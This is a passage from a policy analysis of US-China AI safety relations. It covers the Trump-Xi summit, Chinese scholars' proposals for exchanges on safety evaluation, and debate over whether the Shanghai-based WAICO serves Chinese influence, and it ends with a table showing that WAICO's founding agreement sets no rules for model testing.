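Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main AI agreement Bessent described afterwards was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither government is known to have agreed to share test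 results or unreleased models. The two leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

#### What Chinese experts want from it

Two Chinese scholars proposed exchanges on safety evaluation around the time of the May visit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a broad agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow ones, including technical exchanges on evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging evaluation and red-teaming methods, but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

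Cai's condition helps explain what kind of outside testing could be acceptable in China. It would rule out an American test under American rules but might allow a shared test designed by both countries. She was giving her own view, but it fits the official preference for cooperation between equals.

Chinese developers have also linked testing to computer chips. Several people told Graylin that American export controls leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests, and that the US government would ease the controls if it really cared about safety. There is some truth in this because thorough tests of a large model are expensive, but a company that can afford to train and launch one can usually afford to test it. Developers would also have strong commercial reasons to want more chips even if they did no testing.

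### Influence and exclusion

Critics see WAICO mainly as a tool of Chinese influence. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that China wants it to counterbalance the United States in shaping global norms. WAICO is headquartered in Shanghai, and many of its members depend on Chinese technology or investment. If they adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will be able to sell to them more easily, and Chinese rules on political content may also spread. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on safety in the bilateral talks, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with pressure through export controls.

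The Chinese side replies that the existing arrangements leave out China and most of the developing world. Science and Technology Daily's *WAICO* (2026) calls the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South". The complaint is fair about testing, since the United States did not invite China to the safety institutes' meeting in San Francisco (Geopolitechs, *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*). It is unreasonable to exclude a country from the main forum for government testers and then object when it founds its own.

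But exclusion does not explain why WAICO has no testing function, because China led WAICO's creation and could have proposed a shared laboratory, a common set of dangerous-capability tests or a duty to report serious findings. Any of these would have made WAICO a partial substitute for the network that China could not join. Graylin agrees with the critics about China's intentions, but thinks WAICO's programme of training and access to computing power largely matches what the UN wants to do. He therefore recommends that Western countries take part in WAICO's technical work on evaluation standards, possibly as observers.

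Joining the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an observer seems sensible, since observers would lose little and could argue for tests of weapons and cyber capabilities before the standards are settled. WAICO's first work programme will be better evidence of its purpose than the speeches at its founding. If the programme includes shared tests for systemic risks, the case for cooperation will be much stronger, whatever China hopes to gain from it.

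### The six questions

| Question | WAICO, under its founding agreement as reported |
|---|---|
| Who tests? | Nobody; testing is not a listed function, though the Council could create a subsidiary body |
| Who chooses and pays? | No rule for testers; members fund WAICO, and companies may contribute if the Council approves |
| At what stage? | None set |
| With what access? | No right of access to any model reported |
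| Who decides on publication? | No rule for test results reported |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing specified, and no reported power to stop a release |
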